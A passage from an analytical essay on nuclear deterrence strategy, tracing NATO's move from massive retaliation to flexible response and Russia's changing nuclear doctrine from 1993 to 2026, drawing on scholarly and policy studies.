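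Even with this restraint, the group expected about five million casualties in the first two or three days. If both sides fired only at the battle area along the central front, about 700,000 civilians would be killed or injured, including 400,000 deaths. If they extended their attacks beyond it, the total for Western Europe would rise to 4.4 million casualties, including 2.6 million deaths. In return, NATO would get a stalemate, with the Soviet advance stopped after one day of nuclear fighting and both sides pausing to consider whether to go on.

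The group concluded that NATO could still conduct "worthwhile" nuclear operations, but it expected a decided advantage only for a side whose enemy had no nuclear weapons. It also warned that NATO's forces in Europe could not survive if the Soviet Union replied with large numbers of megaton weapons, each more than 60 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A White House adviser had asked whether Soviet leaders would accept defeat to spare the land they hoped to occupy, and the group answered that this was a matter of "speculative judgment". NATO's nuclear defence would therefore work tolerably only if the Soviet Union chose not to reply on that scale.

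In one of the group's scenarios, NATO's advantage in the air unexpectedly let it hold its defensive line without nuclear weapons. The group did not follow the battle long enough to learn whether the line would have lasted, and it had assumed that NATO would meet force goals that NATO's supreme commander doubted it would reach. Still, the result suggested that a conventional defence might not be hopeless.

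### The argument over massive retaliation

William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, had attacked Dulles's policy within months of the 1954 speech. In *The Requirements of Deterrence* he argued that an opponent must believe a country is willing as well as able to carry out its threat, and judges that willingness partly from the country's past behaviour. The United States had just fought in Korea for three years without using nuclear weapons. If it now threatened to destroy the Soviet Union over a small or distant war, Soviet leaders might well test the threat, and the president would have to start a nuclear war or back down. Kaufmann wanted forces that could fight local wars where they broke out, so that the response was in proportion to the provocation.

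Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, agreed about the problem but at first proposed a different solution. He concluded from Carte Blanche that the power of nuclear weapons "inhibits their use" unless governments have a less drastic way to use them. In *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) he tried to provide one. Small mobile units would fight with low-yield weapons under limits that both sides understood, such as sparing large cities. The two enemies would have had to respect these limits during a nuclear war, with little chance to discuss them. By 1961 Kissinger had largely given up the idea and wanted stronger conventional forces. Burrell quotes his warning that a threat of all-out war might "tempt aggression" if nobody believed it, and might even provoke a pre-emptive attack.

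General Maxwell Taylor made the case that most influenced policy. In *The Uncertain Trumpet*, published after he retired as Army chief of staff in 1959, he argued that massive retaliation left American leaders to choose between defeat on the ground and nuclear war. He called for forces that could respond at every level of conflict, a policy he named flexible response. Taylor had an institutional interest in this argument, since the Army had lost the most from the New Look. A few years earlier, the Army had embraced atomic weapons to defend its budget. Gavin later recalled, "You had to show you could live with nuclear weapons." But Taylor's argument did not depend on his motives, and John F. Kennedy adopted it when he became president in 1961.

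The European allies resisted for six years. Burrell describes three worries. A Europe that could defend itself might no longer need American troops. The Americans might be trying to confine a war to Europe. And a stronger conventional defence might weaken deterrence, because Soviet leaders might think they could attack, fight for a while and stop if things went badly, without facing nuclear weapons. That would make war less risky for the attacker and therefore more likely. For West Germans, a long conventional war was also not much better than a short nuclear one, since both would take place in their country.

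In the earlier calculation, better conventional defences reduce the risk of nuclear retaliation required to deter a determined attacker from 50% to 33%, which supports the American view. But suppose the new defences also persuade the attacker that NATO will wait before using nuclear weapons, so that the risk it expects falls from 60% to 25%. That is below the required 33%, so the attacker is no longer deterred. The Europeans feared this second effect, which nobody could measure. The Americans replied that Soviet leaders had probably stopped believing the risk was anywhere near 60% once American cities were exposed.

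### Counting the Soviet army again

The European position also rested on the belief, which planners had held since the alliance began, that no affordable conventional defence could work. Pedlow quotes their guidance from early 1950 on the need for "methods to compensate for numerical inferiority". In 1961 the usual figure was still 175 Soviet divisions, against about 25 NATO divisions on the central front.

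Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, brought in civilian analysts who questioned the figure of 175 Soviet divisions. Alain Enthoven, who ran their office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later described the work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The analysts began by comparing the number of soldiers per division. The Soviet army had about two million soldiers, or roughly 11,400 for each division, including everyone in headquarters, schools and depots. The US Army had about one million soldiers and only 16 divisions, or more than 60,000 for each. Either the Soviet Union ran its army far more efficiently or the two countries were not counting divisions in the same way.

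The second explanation was correct. Only about a third of the Soviet divisions were near full strength. Another third were partly manned, and the rest had little more than a core of officers and some stored equipment until reservists arrived. Even a full Soviet division was smaller than an American one, with around 10,000 soldiers against 15,000 or more. It also had far fewer support troops to bring up supplies, repair vehicles and replace losses, because Soviet planners meant to keep a division fighting until it was worn out and then send in another.

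Enthoven and Smith's office then compared the two sides by number of soldiers, amount of equipment and cost of forces, leaving out divisions that existed mainly on paper. By the mid-1960s it had concluded that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were roughly equal on the ground in Central Europe. Enthoven and Smith wrote that NATO might have had a conventional option all along.

Many officers thought the analysts' conclusion gave too little weight to Soviet reserves, which could reach the front faster than American reinforcements could cross the Atlantic, and to the attacker's freedom to choose where to mass its troops. Burrell, writing in 1978, still rated NATO's conventional forces as inferior for the whole period from 1950 to 1975. The analysts also worked for a secretary who wanted a conventional option, but the old count had also suited generals, who could use it to ask for larger armies,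 and finance ministers, who could use it to argue that larger armies were pointless.

The recount matters for any state that thinks it needs nuclear weapons to make up for military inferiority, because overestimating the enemy can keep a state weaker than it needs to be. A government that believes it faces 175 good divisions sees no point in paying for five more of its own, so it turns to nuclear weapons. If the true gap is small, those five divisions may close much of it.

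### Flexible response

NATO's ministers adopted the new strategy, MC 14/3, on 12 December 1967. France had left the alliance's military command the year before, partly over this dispute. NATO (1968) set out three kinds of response to an attack:

- **Direct defence** meant defeating the attack at the level at which the enemy chose to fight. This would normally begin with conventional forces, but could include any nuclear weapons that governments had authorised.
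- **Deliberate escalation** meant raising the intensity of the war in steps, to persuade the enemy that going on was not worth the risk. NATO might open another front, use nuclear weapons defensively on the battlefield, fire one as a demonstration, or strike selected military targets.
- **General nuclear response** meant massive strikes on the Soviet Union's nuclear forces, other military targets and cities.

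Deliberate escalation was the main novelty, because it filled the gap MC 14/2 had left between a border incident and general war. NATO now planned for limited nuclear use, much as Schelling had described it. It wrote of an attacker that escalation "weakens his will to continue the conflict", even where it did not defeat the attack.

The planners also changed their estimate of how a war might start. MC 48 had forecast a surprise nuclear attack, but in 1967 they thought the most likely Soviet moves were harassment, a blockade of Berlin or political pressure. They worried that the Soviet Union would quickly seize a small area and then call for negotiations, a problem the Dutch had pointed out ten years earlier. NATO now classed aggression as major, rather than limited, if it put the survival of a member state or of NATO's forces in immediate danger, but it still set no threshold in days or kilometres.

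Under the new strategy, NATO kept the option of using nuclear weapons first. If direct defence failed, it would escalate, and it had to be "manifestly prepared at all times" to do so with nuclear weapons. NATO described the threat of escalation as its main deterrent against anything short of a full nuclear attack. But governments were now to turn to nuclear weapons only after political, economic and conventional military measures had proved insufficient. Under MC 48, a delay of hours might have been fatal, whereas the new strategy assumed that a large conventional attack would leave the allies time to consult.

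NATO was vague about when that moment would come partly to keep Soviet leaders uncertain. It wanted enough flexibility to stop an attacker from "predicting with confidence" how it would respond, so that every kind of attack carried some nuclear risk. The vagueness also came from disagreement among the members. The United States wanted to fight conventionally for as long as possible, while many Europeans wanted NATO to turn to nuclear weapons early, and the wording let each government read its own preference into the text.

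They were just as vague about who would decide. The members without nuclear weapons wanted a say, above all West Germany, where many of the weapons would explode. According to Rawnsley, this pressure, which went back to Carte Blanche, helped to produce the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee in which ministers discussed nuclear policy. But with a formal veto, Soviet leaders would have known that one frightened government could block the response. NATO therefore promised consultation when time allowed and left the final decision to the nuclear powers. In a real war, the allies would probably have had to decide while their front was collapsing.

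After 1967, NATO's own studies generally cast further doubt on whether battlefield nuclear weapons could compensate militarily for weaker conventional forces. The weapons might be more useful as a signal that the alliance was willing to escalate.

NATO raised its nuclear threshold while many of its members still thought they were weaker, which gives some support to Bruusgaard's view that a state can do this before it catches up militarily. The support is limited because the Soviet Union's ability to strike back was growing at the same time, and that alone would have made early nuclear use less attractive.

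### Precision weapons in place of warheads

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons and was still adding tanks. Harold Brown, who became US defence secretary in 1977, and William Perry, his head of research, estimated that Soviet forces had about three times as many tanks and guns. They chose to offset this advantage with electronics, in which the United States had a large lead. Pentagon officials later called this the second offset strategy and the New Look the first.

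In 1972 American aircraft used guided bombs to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived years of attacks with ordinary bombs. Hitting moving tanks far behind the front was harder. In 1978 the Pentagon began a research programme called Assault Breaker to make this possible. An aircraft with a powerful radar would stay over friendly territory and look for columns of vehicles well beyond the front line. A ground station would use the radar data to locate a target and launch a missile. The missile would release small bombs above the column, and each bomb would search for its own tank. In a 1982 test in New Mexico, five of these bombs hit five parked tanks.

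MC 48 had given much the same job to nuclear weapons. Soviet plans relied on fresh divisions that would follow the first wave through any gap. The 1963 study had found that longer-range nuclear weapons could not be relied on to stop such reserves, mainly because NATO would have trouble finding them. Better radar and faster communications addressed that weakness. They also made the threat easier to believe, because a general could use a guided missile without needing a president to authorize nuclear use, killing the people he was defending or inviting a nuclear reply.

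In 1984 NATO added attacks on the follow-on forces to its plans. It was also reducing its nuclear stockpile in Europe, by 1,000 warheads under a 1979 decision and by another 1,400 under a 1983 decision. It did not renounce first use, although in July 1990 its leaders agreed to make nuclear forces "weapons of last resort".

NATO never had to use the new weapons against the Soviet army, and sceptics doubted that they would work in bad weather, under jamming or against a determined enemy. Their first large trial came in early 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq was a much weaker opponent than the Soviet army and fought in open desert, and fewer than a tenth of the coalition's bombs were guided. Even so, Iraq lost most of its armour in Kuwait within weeks, and coalition losses were light. The Soviet Union broke up that December. Russia inherited a shrinking army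 with few weapons of this kind and now faced an alliance with stronger conventional forces.

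## Russia lowers its nuclear threshold, 1991 to 2009

### The balance reverses

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had almost four million people under arms and built about 3,000 tanks and 600 aircraft a year. By 2000 Russia's armed forces had shrunk to 1.2 million, its defence budget was 2% of America's, and its arms factories produced between a tenth and a twentieth of their earlier output. These figures come from *The Transformation of Russian Military Doctrine* by Alexei Arbatov, then deputy chair of the defence committee in the Duma, the lower house of parliament. He reckoned that the Warsaw Pact had outnumbered NATO by three to one in conventional forces less than a decade earlier, and that NATO would outnumber Russia by two or three to one in the next decade. Such ratios deserve the same caution as the old count of 175 Soviet divisions. Arbatov himself thought numbers were an insufficient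 guide, but he believed that training, morale and equipment favoured NATO even more.

Russia was also vulnerable to precision conventional weapons, as NATO had not been in the 1950s. Soviet strategists had been among the first to see how much these weapons would change warfare, and the Gulf War of 1991 showed that they could do jobs that had once required nuclear weapons. The Russian General Staff, which plans the country's wars, then modelled large conventional strikes on Russia. In one scenario, an enemy using only conventional weapons destroyed a quarter of the strategic nuclear forces in Russia's Far East in three days.

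NATO's planners had feared that tanks would overrun West Germany, whereas Russian planners feared that a conventional attack would destroy part of their nuclear arsenal. Russia would have no obvious moment to reply with nuclear weapons, because no single day's losses would justify starting a nuclear war. But it would have fewer nuclear weapons left each day it waited, which would give it a reason to use them early, much as in Ellsberg's "critical risk".

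The state of Russia's defences gave the General Staff real grounds for worry, although the scenario was only a model and the generals, short of money, had a motive to assume the worst. The early-warning system could detect a mass launch of ballistic missiles but not individual launches, let alone low-flying cruise missiles, and several of its sites now lay outside Russia's borders. For several months in early 1998, safety problems left Russia with no missile submarines on patrol.

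### The doctrine of 1993

From the 1970s, official Soviet policy was to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack, and Moscow confirmed this in 1982. In November 1993 President Boris Yeltsin approved a new military doctrine that left out this promise. The arms control researcher Nikolai Sokov notes in *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine* that the government did not explicitly claim a right to first use. The consultant Thomas Moore (2017), in *Tailor-Surgeon, Soviet and Silovik*, calls the Soviet promise "demonstrably false" because Soviet forces were ready for a first strike. If he is right, Russia's declared policy changed more in 1993 than its military options did.

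*The Basic Provisions of the Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (1993), in an English version from the Federation of American Scientists, retained a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nonproliferation Treaty. A country lost this protection if it attacked Russia, Russian troops or Russia's allies while allied to a nuclear power, or if it joined a nuclear power in such an attack. These exceptions covered NATO's non-nuclear members, such as Germany, and any East European country that might join. A critic in The Moscow Times' *Doctrine Under Dispute* considered them the most troublesome part of the doctrine and argued that they broke commitments Russia had made after the failed coup of August 1991.

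In its 1993 military doctrine, the Russian government gave nuclear weapons one main task, deterring a large-scale attack that threatened the country's survival. It also warned that even limited nuclear use might provoke massive use with catastrophic consequences. Sokov concludes that Russia was in effect trying to deter every conflict by threatening world annihilation, and that few could believe such a threat. Dulles had faced the same problem with massive retaliation. The General Staff particularly feared conventional attacks on nuclear forces and early-warning systems, and the doctrine listed these among the things that could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one.

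The policy stayed much the same for six years. When NATO prepared to admit new members in 1996 and 1997, some Russian specialists proposed relying more on nuclear weapons, but the officials drafting a new doctrine rejected the idea. According to Arbatov, the government consistently underfunded the nuclear forces and relaxed their readiness, and nobody took seriously the doctrine's reference to massive air strikes with precision weapons.

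Defence minister Igor Sergeyev and General Anatoly Kvashnin, the chief of the General Staff, quarrelled publicly over how to spend Russia's limited military funds. Sergeyev, who became minister in 1997, had commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based long-range missiles. He wanted to spend on deterring a technologically superior enemy. Kvashnin, whose formative experience was in Afghanistan and Chechnya, wanted better conventional troops for small wars.

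### Why Kosovo mattered

On 24 March 1999 NATO began to bomb Yugoslavia to stop Serbian forces from persecuting Albanians in the province of Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorised the attack, and Russia objected strongly. Over the 78-day campaign, by Arbatov's count, NATO flew 35,000 sorties and hit the country with about 15,000 bombs and missiles, while losing two aircraft and no pilots in combat. The bombing did little damage to the Serbian army in Kosovo, which lost 13 tanks by his count, so NATO turned to economic targets. It destroyed every oil refinery, 68 bridges and 70% of the arms industry.

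Russians saw the war as a threat to themselves because they had a separatist province of their own. According to Arbatov, "Today Yugoslavia – Tomorrow Russia" was a deeply felt public consensus. Military planners imagined NATO punishing Russia for its actions in Chechnya with air strikes on industry, bridges, nuclear bases and command posts. Each strike would be too selective to provoke a nuclear reply, but within days or weeks the strikes would together destroy Russia's ability to retaliate. This matched the General Staff's earlier scenario, and NATO had now shown that it had the means and was willing to act without the UN.

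Russia's nuclear arsenal had also failed to protect a friendly country. Moore writes that Sergeyev had oversold strategic nuclear forces as a way to deter aggression in Russia's sphere of influence, and that the bombing destroyed Russian confidence in them. The arsenal failed to deter NATO because Russia would not have risked its own destruction over Kosovo, and NATO knew it. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what would deter an attack on Russia itself, where Moscow would have had far more at stake.

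Russia's turn towards nuclear weapons began before the Kosovo war. Its military journals had been debating a bigger role for them in regional wars since 1997. On 18 March 1999, six days before NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, the Duma adopted a law that reserved about 40% of defence investment for strategic nuclear forces. The war seems to have settled the debate. In April the Security Council, the president's committee of senior security officials, met with Vladimir Putin as its secretary. According to Sokov, it apparently told the military to find ways of deterring a limited attack like the one on Yugoslavia. Officials decided to modernise both strategic and non-strategic nuclear weapons and to develop a new low-yield warhead. The Independent reported that when Putin, by then president, introduced the resulting doctrine a year later, he linked it partly to NATO's readiness to act without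 UN approval.

### Zapad-99 and the theory of de-escalation

The armed forces tried out the new approach within weeks. Zapad-99 ("West-99"), in the early summer of 1999, was their first large strategic exercise since the Cold War. It included a simulated attack on targets in Norway and the United States with an air-launched, nuclear-armed cruise missile. Sergeyev said publicly that the exercise rehearsed using nuclear weapons after "all measures of conventional defences" had failed.

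Zapad-99 shows that Russian commanders practised nuclear first use against a conventional attack and wanted NATO to know it. In Sergeyev's account, the conventional defence had already collapsed by then, so the exercise is not evidence that they planned to open a war with nuclear weapons. The choice of targets also differed from NATO's in the 1950s. A missile aimed at the United States is meant to make the attacker's government reconsider, since it cannot stop an army at the front.

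The military theorists V. I. Levshin, A. V. Nedelin and M. E. Sosnovsky set out the reasoning in "On the use of nuclear weapons to de-escalate military conflict", an article in the May–June 1999 issue of *Military Thought*, the General Staff's journal. As Sokov summarises it, the theory concerns a regional war, in which a state or coalition attacks Russia for important political ends and Russia's conventional forces cannot cope. Russia would then make a limited nuclear strike, doing damage that outweighs the political and economic benefits the attacker hopes for. The attacker would agree to end the war and return to the situation before it began. An enemy who could foresee this should never attack.

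The strike would therefore only have to do more damage than the attacker's expected gain. In the earlier example, an attacker with 10 to gain would regret its decision after losing 15, well short of 990. Sokov thinks this may explain why the 2000 doctrine required forces able to inflict "predetermined" damage, rather than "unacceptable" damage, the term strategists usually use. He adds that Russia had already used "predetermined" in 1993, so the word proves little by itself.

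In 2001 the American analyst Jacob Kipp, whom Moore quotes, described how Russia might first use non-strategic nuclear weapons against military targets in the region. If the enemy kept attacking, long-range bombers would strike "counter-value" targets, such as cities and industry. Kipp called the chance of avoiding all-out nuclear war in this way "fragile".

NATO had adopted much the same idea in 1967, calling it deliberate escalation. Both versions had the same weakness, because the attacker might reply in kind instead of stopping. Russian theorists were now guessing that NATO's leaders would stop, as American planners had once guessed that Soviet leaders would.

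The idea soon appeared in speeches. At a European summit in late 1999, Yeltsin referred to Russia's nuclear weapons to discourage outside involvement in the second Chechen war, which had begun that autumn. Around the same time, Vladimir Yakovlev, the head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, coined the term "expanded deterrence" for de-escalating limited conflicts.

### The wording of 1993 and 2000

Russia revised its declared policy twice in early 2000. In January it issued a new national security concept, a broad statement of policy that Arms Control Association (2000) compared with the previous version. Putin signed the new military doctrine on 21 April. The Arms Control Association's *Russia's Military Doctrine* (2000) contains the full text. The table shows how the condition for using nuclear weapons against a conventional attack changed.

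| Document | First use against a conventional attack |
|---|---|
| Soviet policy, confirmed in 1982 | Ruled out |
| Military doctrine, November 1993 | No explicit rule, but no pledge against it; main task is to deter a war that threatens Russia's survival |
| Security concept, December 1997 | "in case of a threat to the existence of the Russian Federation" |
| Security concept, January 2000 | Against armed aggression, "if all other means of resolving the crisis have been exhausted" |
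| Military doctrine, April 2000 | Against large-scale aggression, "in situations critical to the national security" |

Between 1993 and 2000 Russia went from saying nothing about first use of nuclear weapons to explicitly claiming a right to it. The condition for using them also loosened, from a threat to the state's existence to a situation critical to national security. A few weeks of air strikes on refineries and bridges would not have met the first condition, but Russia's leaders could easily have said they met the second. Russia now also reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to chemical or biological attacks on itself or its allies.

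Sokov considers the most important change to be that Russia extended the role of nuclear weapons to regional wars. In 1993 it had linked them only to a global war. The doctrine of 2000 distinguished armed conflicts, local wars, regional wars and large-scale wars, and linked nuclear weapons to the last two. A regional war involves several states in one region and may be fought with "both conventional and nuclear weapons". A local war stays within the borders of the states fighting it and has limited aims, and Russia assigned nuclear weapons no role there.

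The April doctrine was narrower than the January concept in one respect, because it required aggression to be "large-scale". It also left the trigger vague, so nobody outside the Kremlin could say how many missiles, or which targets, would make a situation critical. Like NATO's vagueness in 1967, this kept an attacker unsure how far it could safely go.

### The dispute over "escalate to de-escalate"

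Few Western policymakers paid attention to these changes at the time. After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, many reread the texts of 1999 and 2000 and saw in them a strategy they called "escalate to de-escalate". On their reading, Russia might quickly occupy part of a NATO country, such as Estonia or Latvia, and then use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon to deter the alliance from retaking the territory. The US government adopted a version of this view in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review.

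Kristin Ven Bruusgaard rejects this reading in *The Myth of Russia's Lowered Nuclear Threshold* (2017), but identifies three kinds of evidence behind it: the theory of de-escalation, Russia's large stock of non-strategic weapons, and NATO's difficulty in defending the Baltic states. Moore cites a 2016 American study in which Russian troops needed at most 60 hours to reach the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga. He also argues that Russia owned thousands of non-strategic weapons long before it had a theory of de-escalation, so it might keep them for coercion however good its conventional forces became. Military exercises also seemed to support this reading. A Polish source claimed that the Zapad exercise of 2009 included simulated nuclear strikes on Poland, although NATO's internal reports mentioned only missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads.

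This evidence shows that Russia had the weapons and might have had the opportunity, but it is much weaker on intentions. The theorists of 1999 were writing about a large attack on Russia, and they wanted the war to end where it had started, not with Russia keeping conquered land. Still, an aggressor could use a defensive plan by declaring newly seized territory its own and threatening anyone who tries to recover it, and the texts do not rule this out.

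Ven Bruusgaard reads Russia's nuclear policy of 2000 as a stopgap. Russia lowered its nuclear threshold when it had almost no conventional answer to a Western air campaign, and its officials and analysts described heavy reliance on nuclear weapons as temporary, until Russia had better forces. She also finds that no official document ever adopted the theory of de-escalation, even when Russia felt weakest. The timing supports her reading, as does the fact that the new doctrine addressed large regional wars.

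Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Russia presented the doctrine of 2000 as a document for a "transitional period", but it had used the same phrase in 1993, and in both texts the phrase referred to building a new state as well as to military change. Public doctrines also cannot prove what secret plans contain. Ven Bruusgaard replies that a secret policy that flatly contradicted the public one would confuse the enemy Russia wanted to deter. That is a good argument against a complete contradiction, but a secret plan could add detail to a vague public doctrine without contradicting it. Finally, the record of 2000 alone cannot show that the policy was temporary, because that depends on what Russia did after it acquired better weapons.

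The largest study of Russian military writing supports parts of both readings. For *Russian Strategy for Escalation Management*, Kofman, Fink and Edmonds (2020) of CNA, an American research organisation, collected more than 700 Russian articles on deterrence and nuclear weapons published since 1991. The team summarised and coded every article and judged about 150 directly relevant to controlling escalation (Fink and Kofman 2020, a companion report). They found that decades of debate had produced a worked-out system.

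In Kofman and Fink (2020), *Escalation Management and Nuclear Employment in Russian Military Strategy*, the system has several steps:

1. Before a war, Russia displays its forces and shows that it can hit targets the enemy cannot afford to lose, such as power stations.
2. If an attack looks imminent or has begun, it strikes a few economic or military targets with conventional weapons and adds nuclear threats.
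3. If a regional war keeps growing, it may use one nuclear weapon or a small group of them, as a demonstration, against a third country or against enemy troops.
4. If that fails too, it uses nuclear weapons on a large scale to fight the war, and the attempt to control escalation is over.

The limited strikes, whether conventional or nuclear, are meant to inflict what Russian theorists call deterrent damage, a measured "dose" of harm that outweighs what the enemy hopes to gain. Russia then waits for the reaction. The idea plainly comes from the debate of 1999, but the complete sequence took shape later, and in 2000 Russia lacked most of the conventional weapons for the second step.

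Kofman and Fink disagree with both other camps. They find no Russian theory of starting a war and quickly ending it with a nuclear strike, and they report a consensus among Russian military writers that early nuclear coercion would not be believable. They also reject the idea that nuclear weapons are only a stopgap until conventional forces improve, because Russian planners think no conventional missile can match the psychological effect of a nuclear weapon. On this view, better conventional forces postpone nuclear use but do not make it unnecessary.

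The CNA study is strong evidence of how Russian officers think, but weaker evidence of what a Russian president would do. Kofman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody knows how far political leaders trust the military's plans. The method is also least reliable for the 1990s, when the idea of early nuclear use arose. Fink and Kofman often could not establish which institutes the writers of that period worked for, and they know little about the institutes' role in policymaking. An article in *Military Thought* may reflect the General Staff's view or just its author's.

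For the period around 2000, the evidence favors the defensive reading. Russia's planners needed a response to a Western air campaign that might disarm the country, and limited nuclear use was the best one they had. Ven Bruusgaard and the CNA team disagree mostly about what came afterwards.

### Russian doubts

Some of the sharpest critics of early nuclear use were Russian. According to Ven Bruusgaard, several theorists doubted that a nuclear strike would make an enemy stop fighting, because the enemy might feel compelled to respond in kind. Others argued that lowering the threshold would not make the threat more credible, or that Russia's strategic weapons could deter regional wars without smaller ones. In the CNA team's sample, the case for using nuclear weapons much earlier remained "a losing position", according to Fink and Kofman.

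Arbatov raised the most practical objection. He accepted that a suicidal threat might deter a full-scale invasion, but doubted that it would deter selective air and naval strikes like NATO's in the Balkans, even massive and prolonged ones. As in the earlier calculation, a defender will run only a tiny risk of nuclear war for something of little value, so an attacker who destroys such targets one at a time can do great damage without ever making a nuclear reply worth the risk. Nuclear weapons were thus least convincing against the threat that Kosovo had revealed, which the doctrine of 2000 was meant to address.

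Arbatov described a different approach, which the military was already pursuing. Russia would buy modern air defences, fighters, anti-ship missiles and long-range conventional missiles for its heavy bombers. With these it could inflict enough losses on NATO's aircraft and bases to make the alliance either stop or escalate to a full-scale war with a ground offensive. A full-scale war would threaten Russia's survival and so make a nuclear threat believable. Better conventional weapons would therefore partly replace the nuclear threat and also make it more believable. Most of the extra 26 billion roubles in the 2000 defence budget went to such programmes, and that year Russia also widened its conditions for nuclear use.

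Other strategists called this approach "non-nuclear" or "pre-nuclear" deterrence. They wanted accurate conventional missiles that could threaten an enemy's bases and industry from a distance, as NATO's could threaten Russia's. Such a threat is easier to believe than a nuclear one. But in 2000 the sea-launched and air-launched missiles were mostly still designs, and a 1987 treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Arbatov doubted that even a higher defence budget could pay for the missiles along with everything else the armed forces wanted.

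The case for conventional missiles grew stronger over the decade. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that had limited missile defences, and later planned to build some in Europe. Russian planners worried that these defences, though unable to stop a mass launch, might intercept the one or two missiles used in a demonstration strike. Some strategists pointed out that nuclear weapons were useless against the popular uprisings that had toppled governments in Georgia and Ukraine. In 2007 General Yuri Baluyevsky, by then chief of the General Staff, wrote that the doctrine of 2000 had reflected "the means available to the state" at the time, and that a new one should take account of Russia's recovering conventional forces.

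The recovery was slower than Baluyevsky implied. In August 2008 Russia defeated Georgia, a country with fewer than five million people, but its forces performed badly enough to convince the government that they needed a complete overhaul. Higher state revenues made this affordable. In 2010 the short-range Iskander was still the only one of the new missiles in service.

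## Russia with precision missiles and at war in Ukraine, 2010 to 2026

### A narrower condition for nuclear use

In February 2010 Russia adopted a new military doctrine that limited nuclear use in a conventional war to cases where aggression threatened "the very existence of the state". This condition was narrower than the one set in 2000 and close to the one set in 1997. Minic (2025), in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, concludes from Russian military sources that this raised the nuclear threshold. Minic attributes the change to Russia modernising its conventional forces and expecting local wars and conflicts involving subversion more than a conventional war with NATO.

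This seems to confirm Ven Bruusgaard's claim that a state relies less on nuclear threats as its conventional forces improve. Minic also reports that most of the Russian theorists who had put nuclear weapons at the centre of deterrence expected this to be necessary only until some time between 2005 and 2015. But Russia changed the wording of its doctrine before it had most of the new missiles, so it was acting more on the forces it planned to have than on those it had. Relations with the United States were also fairly good in 2010, when the two countries signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Good relations alone may have made a milder doctrine attractive. Some Russian theorists later called the change a serious mistake, arguing that Russia would lose the "strategic initiative" at the start of a war.

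### Non-nuclear deterrence

Russia added the idea of non-nuclear deterrence to its doctrine in 2014. According to Minic, the theorist Klimenko had proposed it in 1997, and the government adopted his definition word for word. *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence* (Akimenko 2021) translates the definition as a set of diplomatic and military measures "aimed at preventing aggression against the Russian Federation through non-nuclear means".

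The main tool was the long-range precision missile, which Russian strategists had already wanted in 2000. A few conventional strikes were meant to make the enemy reconsider, as the theorists of 1999 had hoped a limited nuclear strike would.

Russia now had precision missiles. The road-mobile Iskander fires ballistic missiles with an official range of up to 500 kilometres and can also fire cruise missiles. Ships and submarines carry the Kalibr cruise missile, which can hit targets on land up to 2,500 kilometres away. In October 2015 Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibrs at targets in Syria. Russian bombers also used a new air-launched missile there, the Kh-101. In December 2020 Putin told his defence chiefs that their first task was to keep the nuclear forces ready, but that it was "equally important" to strengthen non-nuclear deterrence, above all with precision weapons.

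### Why the missiles did not replace nuclear weapons

The Iskander and the Kalibr can also carry nuclear warheads. In *The Future Russian Way of War* (Alberque and Golts 2025), William Alberque, a former NATO official, calls it a fundamental misunderstanding to think that Russia will rely less on nuclear weapons once it trusts its conventional missiles, since it keeps building missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because one design for both jobs is cheaper than two, even for a government that plans to rely less on nuclear weapons.

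Minic finds that leading Russian theorists never considered conventional missiles a credible alternative to nuclear weapons, because of their cost and limited effect. Akimenko suggests a practical reason, that Russia probably thought it had too few conventional missiles for a war with NATO. He points out that some weak states respond to inferiority by relying on nuclear weapons and others by improving their conventional forces, and that Russia did both.

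Russia also feared for the survival of its nuclear forces. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, a Royal United Services Institute study, argue that this old fear became acute from about 2017, as the United States improved its precision missiles and missile defences and introduced new low-yield warheads. A state that fires one nuclear weapon and holds back the rest must be confident that the rest will survive retaliation. Otherwise it has a reason to fire many at once or none at all. Russia's fear grew even though its conventional forces were probably the strongest they had been since the Soviet Union broke up. Better conventional forces could do little to ease it, because it came from the enemy's ability to attack the nuclear arsenal itself.

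### The warheads Russia kept

Outsiders have to estimate the number of Russia's non-strategic warheads. The US government put it at 2,000 to 4,000 around 2011 and has more recently put it at 1,000 to 2,000. The decline fits the idea that Russia came to rely on these weapons less, but Russia may have retired many of them because they were decades old.

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate: in March 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads for use by its forces, of which about 2,600 were strategic and 1,794 non-strategic. The table shows the paper's breakdown of the non-strategic warheads.

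| Russian forces | Estimated non-strategic warheads, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Navy (cruise missiles, torpedoes, depth charges and others) | 767 |
| Air force (bombers and fighters) | 488 |
| Air, missile and coastal defence | 307 |
| Ground-launched missiles (including the Iskander) | 232 |
| Total | 1,794 |

A year earlier the same research group had estimated 1,477. It raised the figure mainly because US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, announced in March 2026 that Russia had "up to 2,000". The increase is therefore weak evidence that Russia built more warheads. In 2020 the command had predicted that the Russian stockpile would grow significantly, but Kristensen and colleagues find that it has not. They have little confidence in the exact number, because nearly all the launchers can also fire conventional weapons, and counting them does not show how many have nuclear warheads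 assigned. Russia appears to store the warheads away from the launchers.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Russia refused American proposals to limit these weapons and described them as an offset to the conventional superiority of the United States and NATO. Kristensen and colleagues add other motives: many of Russia's likely targets are near its borders, China's conventional forces are growing, and without these warheads Russia's stockpile would be about 40% smaller and well below the combined American, British and French total. Russia would probably keep some of them even if NATO's conventional advantage disappeared.

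### What the war did to Russia's conventional forces

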